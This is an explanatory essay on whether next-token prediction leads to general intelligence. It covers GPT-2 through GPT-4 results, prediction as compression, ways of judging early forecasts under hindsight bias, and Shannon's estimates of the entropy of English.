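# Early Views on Prediction as a Path to General Intelligence, and Which Proved Right

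## What prediction means here, and what GPT-2 to GPT-4 did

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, character or token of a text, given what came before. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models. Developers train such a model on a single task, predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Most of today's AI assistants and software agents start from a model of this kind.

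The idea that prediction could lead to general intelligence is much older than the GPT models, and researchers disagreed for decades before 2018 about how much it could achieve. Some information theorists and compression researchers held that a machine able to predict text very well would need much of what people call intelligence. Many linguists and critics of statistical AI thought prediction was the wrong kind of method, however far anyone took it. Others expected that a machine would need senses, a body or built-in rules. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment until OpenAI built good enough predictors in GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

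### How a language model predicts

These models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words get a token each, and rare strings are split into smaller pieces. The smallest pieces are single bytes, so the model can assign a probability to any string.

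A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over the other fifty thousand tokens. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

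To score an existing text, the software multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. The product equals the probability of the whole text. This identity holds for any distribution over sequences, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also get the probabilities of whole documents right.

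The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program takes a passage of real text, checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

### Measuring prediction in bits

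An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. An event that is certain carries none, an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Entropy is the average of this quantity when the true probabilities P are known: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict.

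Cross-entropy is the average surprise, in bits, when events follow P but a model predicts them with probabilities Q: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x). Treating the biased coin as fair gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit per toss, about 0.53 bits more than the coin's entropy. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and equals it only when Q matches P. Training a language model means lowering its cross-entropy.

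Nobody knows P for English, so researchers average −log₂ Q over real text that the model did not train on. This score includes both the model's errors and the unpredictability of the text itself, and better models can remove only the errors.

Researchers commonly report the score as bits per character or perplexity. Bits per character is the total number of bits divided by the number of characters, so researchers can compare systems that split text into different units. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per word or token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

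OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, reported that the model needed 0.98 bits per character on text8, a standard test set made from Wikipedia. The earlier record was 1.08. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of older text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported 20.5 for GPT-3, a fall from about 5.2 bits per word to about 4.4.

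### Prediction as compression

Lossless compression replaces a file with a shorter code from which a decoder can recover the original exactly. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains that it works by giving common patterns short codes and rare patterns long ones. A compressor therefore needs an estimate of which patterns are common, and a predictive model supplies one. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, is the standard way to turn the model's predictions into a code.

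Take a message of three symbols, and suppose that the model gives the symbols that actually occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4.

1. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first symbol gets half, say from 0 to 1/2.
2. The coder divides that half among the possible second symbols. The actual one gets an eighth of it, say the top eighth, from 28/64 to 32/64.
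3. The actual third symbol gets a quarter of what remains, say from 28/64 to 29/64.

Every number in this last interval begins 0.011100 in binary, so the six digits 011100 identify the message. The interval is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64 wide. Applying −log₂ p to each symbol gives 1 + 3 + 2 bits, which is also six. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions. It finds which part of the first interval contains the number, reads off the first symbol, feeds that symbol to the model and repeats the process for the next one.

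Real intervals rarely end so neatly, but this adds only about a bit to the entire message. The code's length is therefore almost exactly the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, which is the model's cross-entropy on that text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also explains.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that ordinary language-model training already optimizes for compression.

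"Language Modeling Is Compression" tested a trained predictor on kinds of data it was not mainly trained on. The paper combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, and left the model's parameters fixed. This compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The model beat these specialised programs by using regularities within samples of only about 2,000 bytes.

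These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the common program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. But Llama 2's parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues included them, the compressed version was 14 times larger than the original. Anyone who uses compression to measure understanding has to decide whether to include the model's size.

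The equivalence between prediction and compression is a mathematical result about code length. It doesn't settle whether a system needs anything like reasoning to produce short codes, which is an empirical question. Most of the early evidence on that question came from the GPT models.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019 the usual way to build a language system was to collect thousands of labelled examples of one task and train on those. Radford and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Their alternative relied on ordinary web pages, which already contain demonstrations of many tasks. An English article may quote a French sentence and then write "which translates as", and a model can predict the next words well only if it can translate. Formally, the answer to a question is part of a sequence, so a perfect predictor of the sequence would also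 answer the question perfectly. They did not know whether real training would get anywhere near perfect prediction.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only to predict the next token in text from 8 million web pages. The researchers then tested it "zero-shot", meaning without training it on the task being tested. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling test sets. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was designed to test common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7%, and the human score was above 92%. GPT-2 also matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of answering questions about a passage.

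GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, it produced something like a summary, but one that scored barely higher on the standard measure than three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions. Its translations from French into English were far worse than those of the best system that had learned without paired texts. It was still surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the team had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. OpenAI also noted more basic failures, such as stories in which fires burn under water. GPT-2 showed that prediction could produce many skills at once, but not that any of them would become good.

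Brown and colleagues tested how a language model's abilities change with size. They kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 and trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had. For comparison, they also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters.

GPT-3's advance over earlier models was stronger in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. The prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples in the "few-shot" condition, one in the "one-shot" condition, and only an instruction in the "zero-shot" condition. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat systems that had trained on the quiz and could look things up. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic,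 unscramble words and use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition.

The LAMBADA test, which asks for the final word of a passage, shows what the examples contribute. Without them, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must end the sentence, so a model often predicts a sensible continuation that is wrong. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with a few fill-in-the-blank examples that showed the format. GPT-2 had scored 63.2%.

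As training compute rose across the eight models, cross-entropy fell smoothly and scores on most tasks improved. This was better evidence for the old claim about prediction than any single score, because it linked better prediction to gains in many skills that the models hadn't been specifically trained for. But GPT-3 did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. A bug in a filter also left some test material in its training data, though the team found little effect on most results. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met in training, and critics and supporters have argued about this ever since.

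### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no parameter count and no details of the hardware or training data. It does confirm that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token, then trained it further on human feedback. The model also accepted images as input. By then, loss had become predictable enough that OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

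GPT-4 drew attention for its performance on exams written for people. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States, compared with 213 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It placed around the 88th percentile on the law school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admission test. It did much worse on the Advanced Placement English literature exam, where it scored 2 out of 5, and in competitive programming, where it ranked below the 5th percentile.

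In the GPT-4 Technical Report, the base model did as well on average on multiple-choice questions as the finished model, which had also been trained on human feedback. This ability therefore came mostly from next-token prediction during pretraining. GPT-4 also got the same bar exam score without image input, though images helped on some mathematical tests.

OpenAI put the bar exam score at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed this. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so estimates have relied on charts from the state of Illinois, and a score near 300 reaches the 90th percentile only on the chart for February. Many who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups:

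| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The paper's abstract puts GPT-4's overall score at about the 48th percentile among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team had graded the essays. *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news report on the dispute, says that team rejects his conclusion. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from the team's university, Illinois Tech, gives the 90th percentile and reports that GPT-4 got 75%, compared with a human average of 68%.

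Martínez has the stronger argument about percentiles, because a group made up largely of people who have already failed does not represent human candidates in general. Even after his correction, a text predictor with some further training still scores near the middle of the people who qualify as lawyers, and he himself calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap. His more serious objection is that the exam does not resemble lawyers' daily work, so a good score need not mean that a system can do the job.

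### General intelligence, and where AI stands in December 2026

People who argued about whether prediction could lead to general intelligence often meant different things by "general intelligence". In the least demanding sense, it means one system that can do many tasks without separate training for each. GPT-2 barely met that standard, but GPT-3 clearly did. A stricter sense requires the all-round mental ability of a well-educated person, which GPT-4 matched on many exams but not on others. Some theorists mean a system that would learn to predict any computable pattern, an ideal that no real machine can reach.

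General intelligence can also mean, in a practical sense, being able to do the work that people are paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, distinguish this from the ability of an educated individual, because the economy pools the skills of many specialists. This makes the standard broader than any one person could meet.

Their index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, although models by then already did very well on tests of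 knowledge.

The rate then rose quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 20.8%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The systems at the top of the index are next-token predictors with a lot of added post-training, software tools and supervision. The index also excludes physical labour and any project that requires dealing with people during the work.

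## How to judge whether an early claim was prescient

Many old sentences can look like forecasts of the GPT models. Researchers wrote about prediction and intelligence for decades, so some of what they wrote was bound to fit by luck, and other passages seem to fit only because the reader knows how the models turned out. A fair judgment requires applying the same standard to supporters and critics of prediction as a path to general intelligence.

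### What counts as a forecast

A prescient claim meets four criteria. It appears in a dated text, because people's memories of what they once thought are unreliable. It could have turned out false. It conflicts with a view that others held at the time, since predicting what everyone expected deserves little credit. And its writer shows some commitment to it, for example by giving a probability or defending it at length against opponents.

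Many well-known statements about prediction lack one or more of these parts. A theorem follows from its assumptions whatever engineers later build, so the equivalence between prediction and compression would hold even if GPT-2 had produced gibberish. Someone who proves such a result deserves credit for the proof, but has made a forecast only if they also claimed something about real machines. Similarly, if a writer defines intelligence as the ability to predict, no experiment could show that a good predictor lacks intelligence.

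A research bet is harder to classify, because working on an idea doesn't show how likely the researcher thought it was to succeed. Someone who spends ten years building predictive networks evidently thinks the approach is worth trying, but even an idea with a 10% chance of success can be worth trying if the reward is large enough. Priority claims, such as those of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, are a separate matter. They are about who had an idea or built something first, and a person can build something without foreseeing where it will lead.

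Passing remarks deserve the least credit, because a writer who includes one hopeful sentence in a paper about something else loses nothing if it is wrong, particularly if it contains the word "might". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context.

### The four counts

Even a real forecast can be only partly right. Suppose a researcher had written in 1990, "By 2025, a machine that learns to predict what comes next will answer questions on almost any subject. A thousand books will be enough to train it, but only if it also watches video. It will store what it learns as rules that a linguist could read." This hypothetical claim counts as a forecast because it has a date and could have failed in several ways.

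| Count | Question | The invented claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Would learning to predict work? | Yes | Right: GPT-3 could do many tasks without separate training for each |
| Data scale | How much data would it need? | A thousand books | Wrong: GPT-2 trained on 8 million web pages and was still poor at many tasks |
| Modality | Is text enough, or does the system need senses? | It needs video | Wrong: GPT-3 learned its skills from text |
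| Mechanism | What kind of system would it be? | One that stores readable rules | Wrong: the GPT models store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers |

The first sentence alone would make the researcher seem visionary, but a laboratory that followed the whole claim would have collected a thousand books and some video, built a rule-learning program, and probably given up. Whether the claim was right about the direction also depends on what the researcher meant by general intelligence.

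### What hindsight does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them were told something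 false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

The six versions of the experiment included 24 such outcome reports. In every case, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won.

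The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-language version, students rated its relevance at 4.28 if they did not know the outcome, 5.78 if they believed that the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a sentence about prediction in an old paper may have looked unremarkable until GPT-4 gave readers a reason to pick it out.

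In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the uninformed students had, by an average of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he told students the outcome and asked them to guess how other students, who had not known it, had answered. Their guesses for the reported outcome were too high in 14 of 16 cases, by an average of 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to that of a historian, who has to work out what researchers in 1990 could reasonably have expected.

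People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students (119 in all, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence) to give probabilities for possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, the students had to recall those probabilities. About three-quarters generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. A researcher's memory, in an interview, of having expected language models to work is therefore much weaker evidence than something the researcher published beforehand.

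Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found a clear effect in 890 people, with an average size of 0.60 standard deviations according to FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 with all its comparisons pooled. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is so similar to that of the 2025 study that the two may report the same data.

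These failures cast more doubt on the size of the bias than on its existence. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on it, and Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence from medicine, law, patents and other fields. The review concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. For early claims about prediction, reconstructing those perspectives means reading what a writer's opponents were publishing in the same years.

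Judging an early claim also means going back to the original text, because later accounts can be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Hindsight bias*, for example, attributes the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but it comes from a paper Fischhoff wrote alone.

Hindsight can inflate an early writer's reputation, but it can also make a bold forecast look obvious, because readers forget how unlikely the outcome once seemed. A writer who defended language modelling when most colleagues dismissed it may therefore get too little credit.

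### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how forecasters respond when their predictions are on record. For a 2005 book, he collected about 29,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts. Many who were wrong found reasons not to count the failure. Tetlock and colleagues describe two standard defences: the predicted event almost happened, or it will still happen eventually.

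In his book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins writes that experts often excused their own errors as near misses, but almost none of them offered the same excuse to their opponents. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Even when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, the weaker group of forecasters did not catch up.

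That weaker group was the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. He contrasted them with foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds. He also used the probabilities each expert had stated earlier to calculate how much the expert should have changed an opinion after a surprise. Foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs only 19%.

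Whole schools of thought can do the same. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls what American experts expected of the Soviet Union before Gorbachev came to power. Liberals feared that Reagan was driving the Soviets back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought the system could not change. Neither side expected radical reform, but nearly everyone felt vindicated after it happened. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the change.

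Both supporters and critics of the prediction view can use these defences. A supporter whose deadline passed can say that the machines arrived eventually. A critic can say that language models will still reach a limit, or that they only come close to understanding. These statements may be true, but they are new forecasts, and the old ones still count as failures.

### How much a successful forecast is worth

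A correct forecast is good evidence for a theory only if the outcome would have been much less likely if the theory were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds.

A writer who held the theory that learning to predict text leads to general intelligence might have concluded that computers would get better at handling language. That outcome might be 90% likely if the theory is true, but still 80% likely if it is false, because other methods would probably have improved too. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so someone who had given the theory a 10% chance should raise that to about 11% after seeing the outcome.

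Another writer might have concluded that a program trained mainly to predict text would pass the bar exam by 2025. Suppose this was 30% likely if the theory is true and 2% likely if it is false. The ratio is 0.30/0.02 = 15, so the same 10% probability should rise to about 62%. The second writer deserves far more credit, even though the forecast was likely to fail.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) makes the ratio easier to picture by treating rival forecasters as gamblers and scoring them by how much money they end up with. If two gamblers start with equal sums and spread them over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the one who gave the actual outcome 30% finishes with 15 times as much as the one who gave it 2%. Researchers score language models in a closely related way, by surprise. The two gamblers' surprise differs by log₂ 15, or about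 3.9 bits. For the vague claim, the difference is about 0.17 bits.

The numbers in these examples are made up. For real claims they are hard to estimate, especially the second probability, because it requires imagining a world in which one's own theory is wrong. According to Collins, few of Tetlock's experts did this without prompting. Hindsight makes it harder by making the outcome seem more likely to have happened anyway.

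Luck also matters when there are many forecasters to choose from. Suppose that 50 writers each make one claim, and that each claim has a 5% chance of coming true by luck alone. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. So there is a 92% chance that at least one writer will seem prescient, and on average 2.5 will. A class on superforecasting published by Edge (2015) makes the same point about winners in general, that statistically somebody had to win.

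A longer record of correct claims is much harder to explain by luck. If each writer makes two independent claims, each with the same 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets both right is only about 12%. A celebrated writer's other predictions are therefore worth checking, including those nobody quotes any more.

### Credit without numbers

This standard may seem unfair to early thinkers. Scientists rarely attached probabilities or dates to their hopes, and inventing precise figures would have made their work worse. Choosing the direction may also have been the hardest part. If most experts in a field thought statistical prediction was a dead end, a writer who argued at length that it would work risked being wrong. In the calculation above, a claim about direction can have a high likelihood ratio even if it contains no numbers.

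That is a good argument for giving such writers credit, but only for getting the direction right. Someone who said that prediction would work did not necessarily foresee that it would take billions of words, that text would go so far without the senses, or that the successful systems would be large neural networks. People who agreed about the direction could disagree about all of these.

Getting the direction right also deserves only modest credit unless the writer ruled something out. On a yes-or-no question, about half of those who guess will be right. And if a claim has no time limit, its defenders can always say that it hasn't come true yet. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended themselves similarly, saying they had understood the long-term trend even if they had missed particular events. Collins notes that their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could have been right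 about the trend.

The same limit applies to critics, whose error on one claim is no reason to dismiss another. A linguist who wrongly said that prediction would lead nowhere may still have been right that a child needs far less language than a machine does.

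## Shannon and the statistical modelling of English

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory in 1948 with a paper on how to send messages efficiently and reliably. A telegraph company can send more messages over the same line if it knows which ones are likely, so Shannon needed a statistical description of English. His models were among the earliest language models, and researchers still score such models in bits, the unit his paper introduced.

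### Shannon's imitations of English

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, printed a series of artificial samples of English, each using more of the language's statistics than the one before. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In the first sample, which begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", every symbol was equally likely. In the second, each symbol appeared as often as it does in English, regardless of its neighbours. In the third, each symbol depended on the previous one. In the fourth, which begins "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS", each depended on the previous two.

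Shannon then switched to whole words. When he chose each word based only on the one before it, the passage began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noted that the samples read reasonably well over stretches about twice as long as those he had used to build them.

Shannon made some of these samples using only a book. To imitate letter pairs, he opened the book at random and copied down a letter. He then turned to another random page, read until he found the same letter, copied the letter after it, and repeated the process with that new letter. Letters that often follow T in English also tend to follow T on a random page, so he got the right probabilities without counting anything. He stopped at word pairs because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

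Such a system is now called an n-gram model, a language model that predicts the next symbol or word from counts of short sequences. GPT-2 also generates text one step at a time, but each choice depends on far more of the earlier text.

### The guessing game

Shannon also wanted to know how predictable English is when a reader can use all the preceding text, but he could not find this by counting letter sequences. If 27 symbols are equally likely, each carries log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, and a table of all five-symbol sequences would have needed more than 14 million entries.

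Shannon also estimated the entropy of English from word frequencies, using the rule that the nth most common word has a probability of about 0.1/n. He calculated 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 per letter, but he made an arithmetic mistake. The rule gives about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 per letter.

Shannon's better idea, published in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, was to use a person as the predictor. Anyone who speaks a language, he wrote, "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". In the simplest version of his game, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and was told the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 69% of the letters correctly. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

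In the second version, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. One passage began "THERE IS NO REVERSE ON A MOTORCYCLE". The first R in "REVERSE" took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the E, R and S that followed took one each. The person guessed 79 of the 102 symbols on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

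Shannon pointed out that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. Suppose the guesser had a twin who always made the same guesses in the same order. Given only the numbers, the twin could recover the text by counting through his own guesses. The numbers are easier to compress than the letters because the guesser is usually right on the first guess, so most of them are 1. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it in the same way.

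For his main measurements, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. In a further test the guesser knew the previous 100 letters.

### How guesses become bits

The number of guesses doesn't determine the exact entropy, because it doesn't measure how confident the guesser was. If someone finds the right letter on the first guess 80% of the time, on the second 10% and on the third 10%, at least two kinds of text could have produced these results.

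- At every position, one letter has a probability of 0.8 and two others have a probability of 0.1 each. The entropy is then about 0.92 bits per letter.
- At 70% of positions, only one letter is possible. At the other 30%, three letters are equally likely. The first guess is still right 80% of the time (70% plus a third of 30%), but the entropy is only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or about 0.48 bits.

Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess number i, the entropy cannot be higher than −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ or lower than Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. The upper limit holds for any guesser, but the lower one assumes an ideal guesser who always tries the letters in order of their true probability.

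| Previous letters known | Right on first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The first two rows come from frequency tables, and the others from human guesses. Each of the lower rows is based on only 100 guesses, and the results for 4 to 14 known letters fluctuate considerably. Shannon acknowledged the sampling error and that his guesser was not ideal, but rough calculations persuaded him that the lower bound still held. He concluded that English carries about one bit per letter and is therefore about 75% redundant, up from the 50% he had estimated from sequences of up to eight letters.

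In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the compression researcher Matt Mahoney later narrowed the range by simulating the game with computer models. He knew each model's entropy, so he could see where it fell between the two bounds. His simulations suggested that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits or less.

### What Shannon did and did not claim

Neither of Shannon's two papers presents prediction as a route to machine intelligence. Near the beginning of the 1948 paper, he writes that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". In 1951 he mentioned a machine that makes the best possible guesses, and a communication system with identical predictors at each end, but only to explain how a text could be shortened and recovered. He was interested in intelligent machines, but his 1950 proposal for a chess computer relied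 on searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions.

Shannon noticed how much knowledge good guessing uses. He listed familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar, and he attributed the errors at the start of words to the writer's "line of thought", which can branch there. But he was describing knowledge that people already have when they play the guessing game. He did not claim that a machine could acquire it by practising, so he deserves credit for the measurement rather than for a forecast.

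Mahoney made a stronger claim than Shannon, writing that predicting text as well as a human "is equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". This claim could turn out to be false, unlike anything in Shannon's papers.

### Betting on the next letter

In 1978 Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford University, and his co-author R. C. King found a way to measure the guesser's confidence. Their players divided their money among all 27 symbols instead of naming letters in order. The bet on the correct symbol paid 27 times the stake, and the players lost their other bets.

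A player who puts a third of the money on the correct letter ends the round with nine times as much. The estimate for that letter is log₂ 27 − log₂ 9, or about 1.58 bits, which equals −log₂(1/3). Over a long text, the estimate is log₂ 27 minus the average increase per letter in log₂ of the player's money. Debowski (2018) gives the general result that this figure cannot stay below the true entropy in the long run, however cleverly someone bets. The game therefore provides an upper bound on the entropy, and bad betting makes the estimate too high.

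Cover and King used another passage from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Twelve people bet on 75 characters, with access to the book up to that point, and spent an average of about five hours each. The average player scored 1.59 bits per character and the best scored 1.29. Combining everyone's bets gave 1.25, and the study's result is usually given as about 1.3. That figure agrees with Shannon's upper bound, but it comes from a single short passage.

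### IBM's trigram model

Until 1992, the best estimates of the entropy of English had depended on human predictions. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) used a computer model instead. The team worked at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek had led research on speech recognition since the 1970s.

The IBM model was a trigram model, which predicts each word or punctuation mark from the previous two, mainly by counting. If "States" often follows "the United" in the training text, the model gives it a high probability after those words. But many reasonable three-word sequences never occur even in a large collection of text, and simple counting would give them a probability of zero. The IBM model therefore averaged four estimates, based on the previous two words, the previous word, the overall frequency of the next word, and an equal probability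 for every word. The estimate from the previous two words got more weight when those words had appeared together many times.

The team trained the model on 583 million words, including news stories, encyclopedias, Canadian parliamentary debates and office correspondence. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, Brown University's collection of 500 samples of American prose published in 1961. The model needed 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.43 for the standard Unix compression program.

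The model's 1.75 bits per character is about half a bit more than the roughly 1.25 for Cover and King's combined players. Over a six-character word, that adds up to about three bits, which leaves the model as uncertain as if it had about eight times as many equally likely choices. Brown and colleagues at IBM thought people could probably predict English better than their model. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis, then at Stanford, was still asking why humans were so much better at this than machines.

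Part of the gap came from the way researchers measured it. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, noted that people had chosen from 27 symbols when predicting text, while most computer models had to choose from a full set of keyboard characters. With the smaller alphabet, more training text and an improved method, they reduced a computer model's score to 1.46 bits per character.

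### How GPT-2 compares

GPT-2 needed 0.98 bits per character on text8. On enwik8, another test made from Wikipedia, Radford and colleagues reported 0.93 bits per byte, compared with an earlier record of 0.99. A byte is usually one character in English text. At first sight, GPT-2 seems to have predicted English better than the human players.

| Predictor | Text | Symbols | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
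| Shannon's guesser | Biography of Jefferson | 27 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King's players | The same biography | 27 | About 1.3 |
| Trigram model (Brown and colleagues at IBM) | American prose from 1961 | 95 | 1.75 |
| GPT-2 on text8 | Simplified Wikipedia text | 27 | 0.98 |
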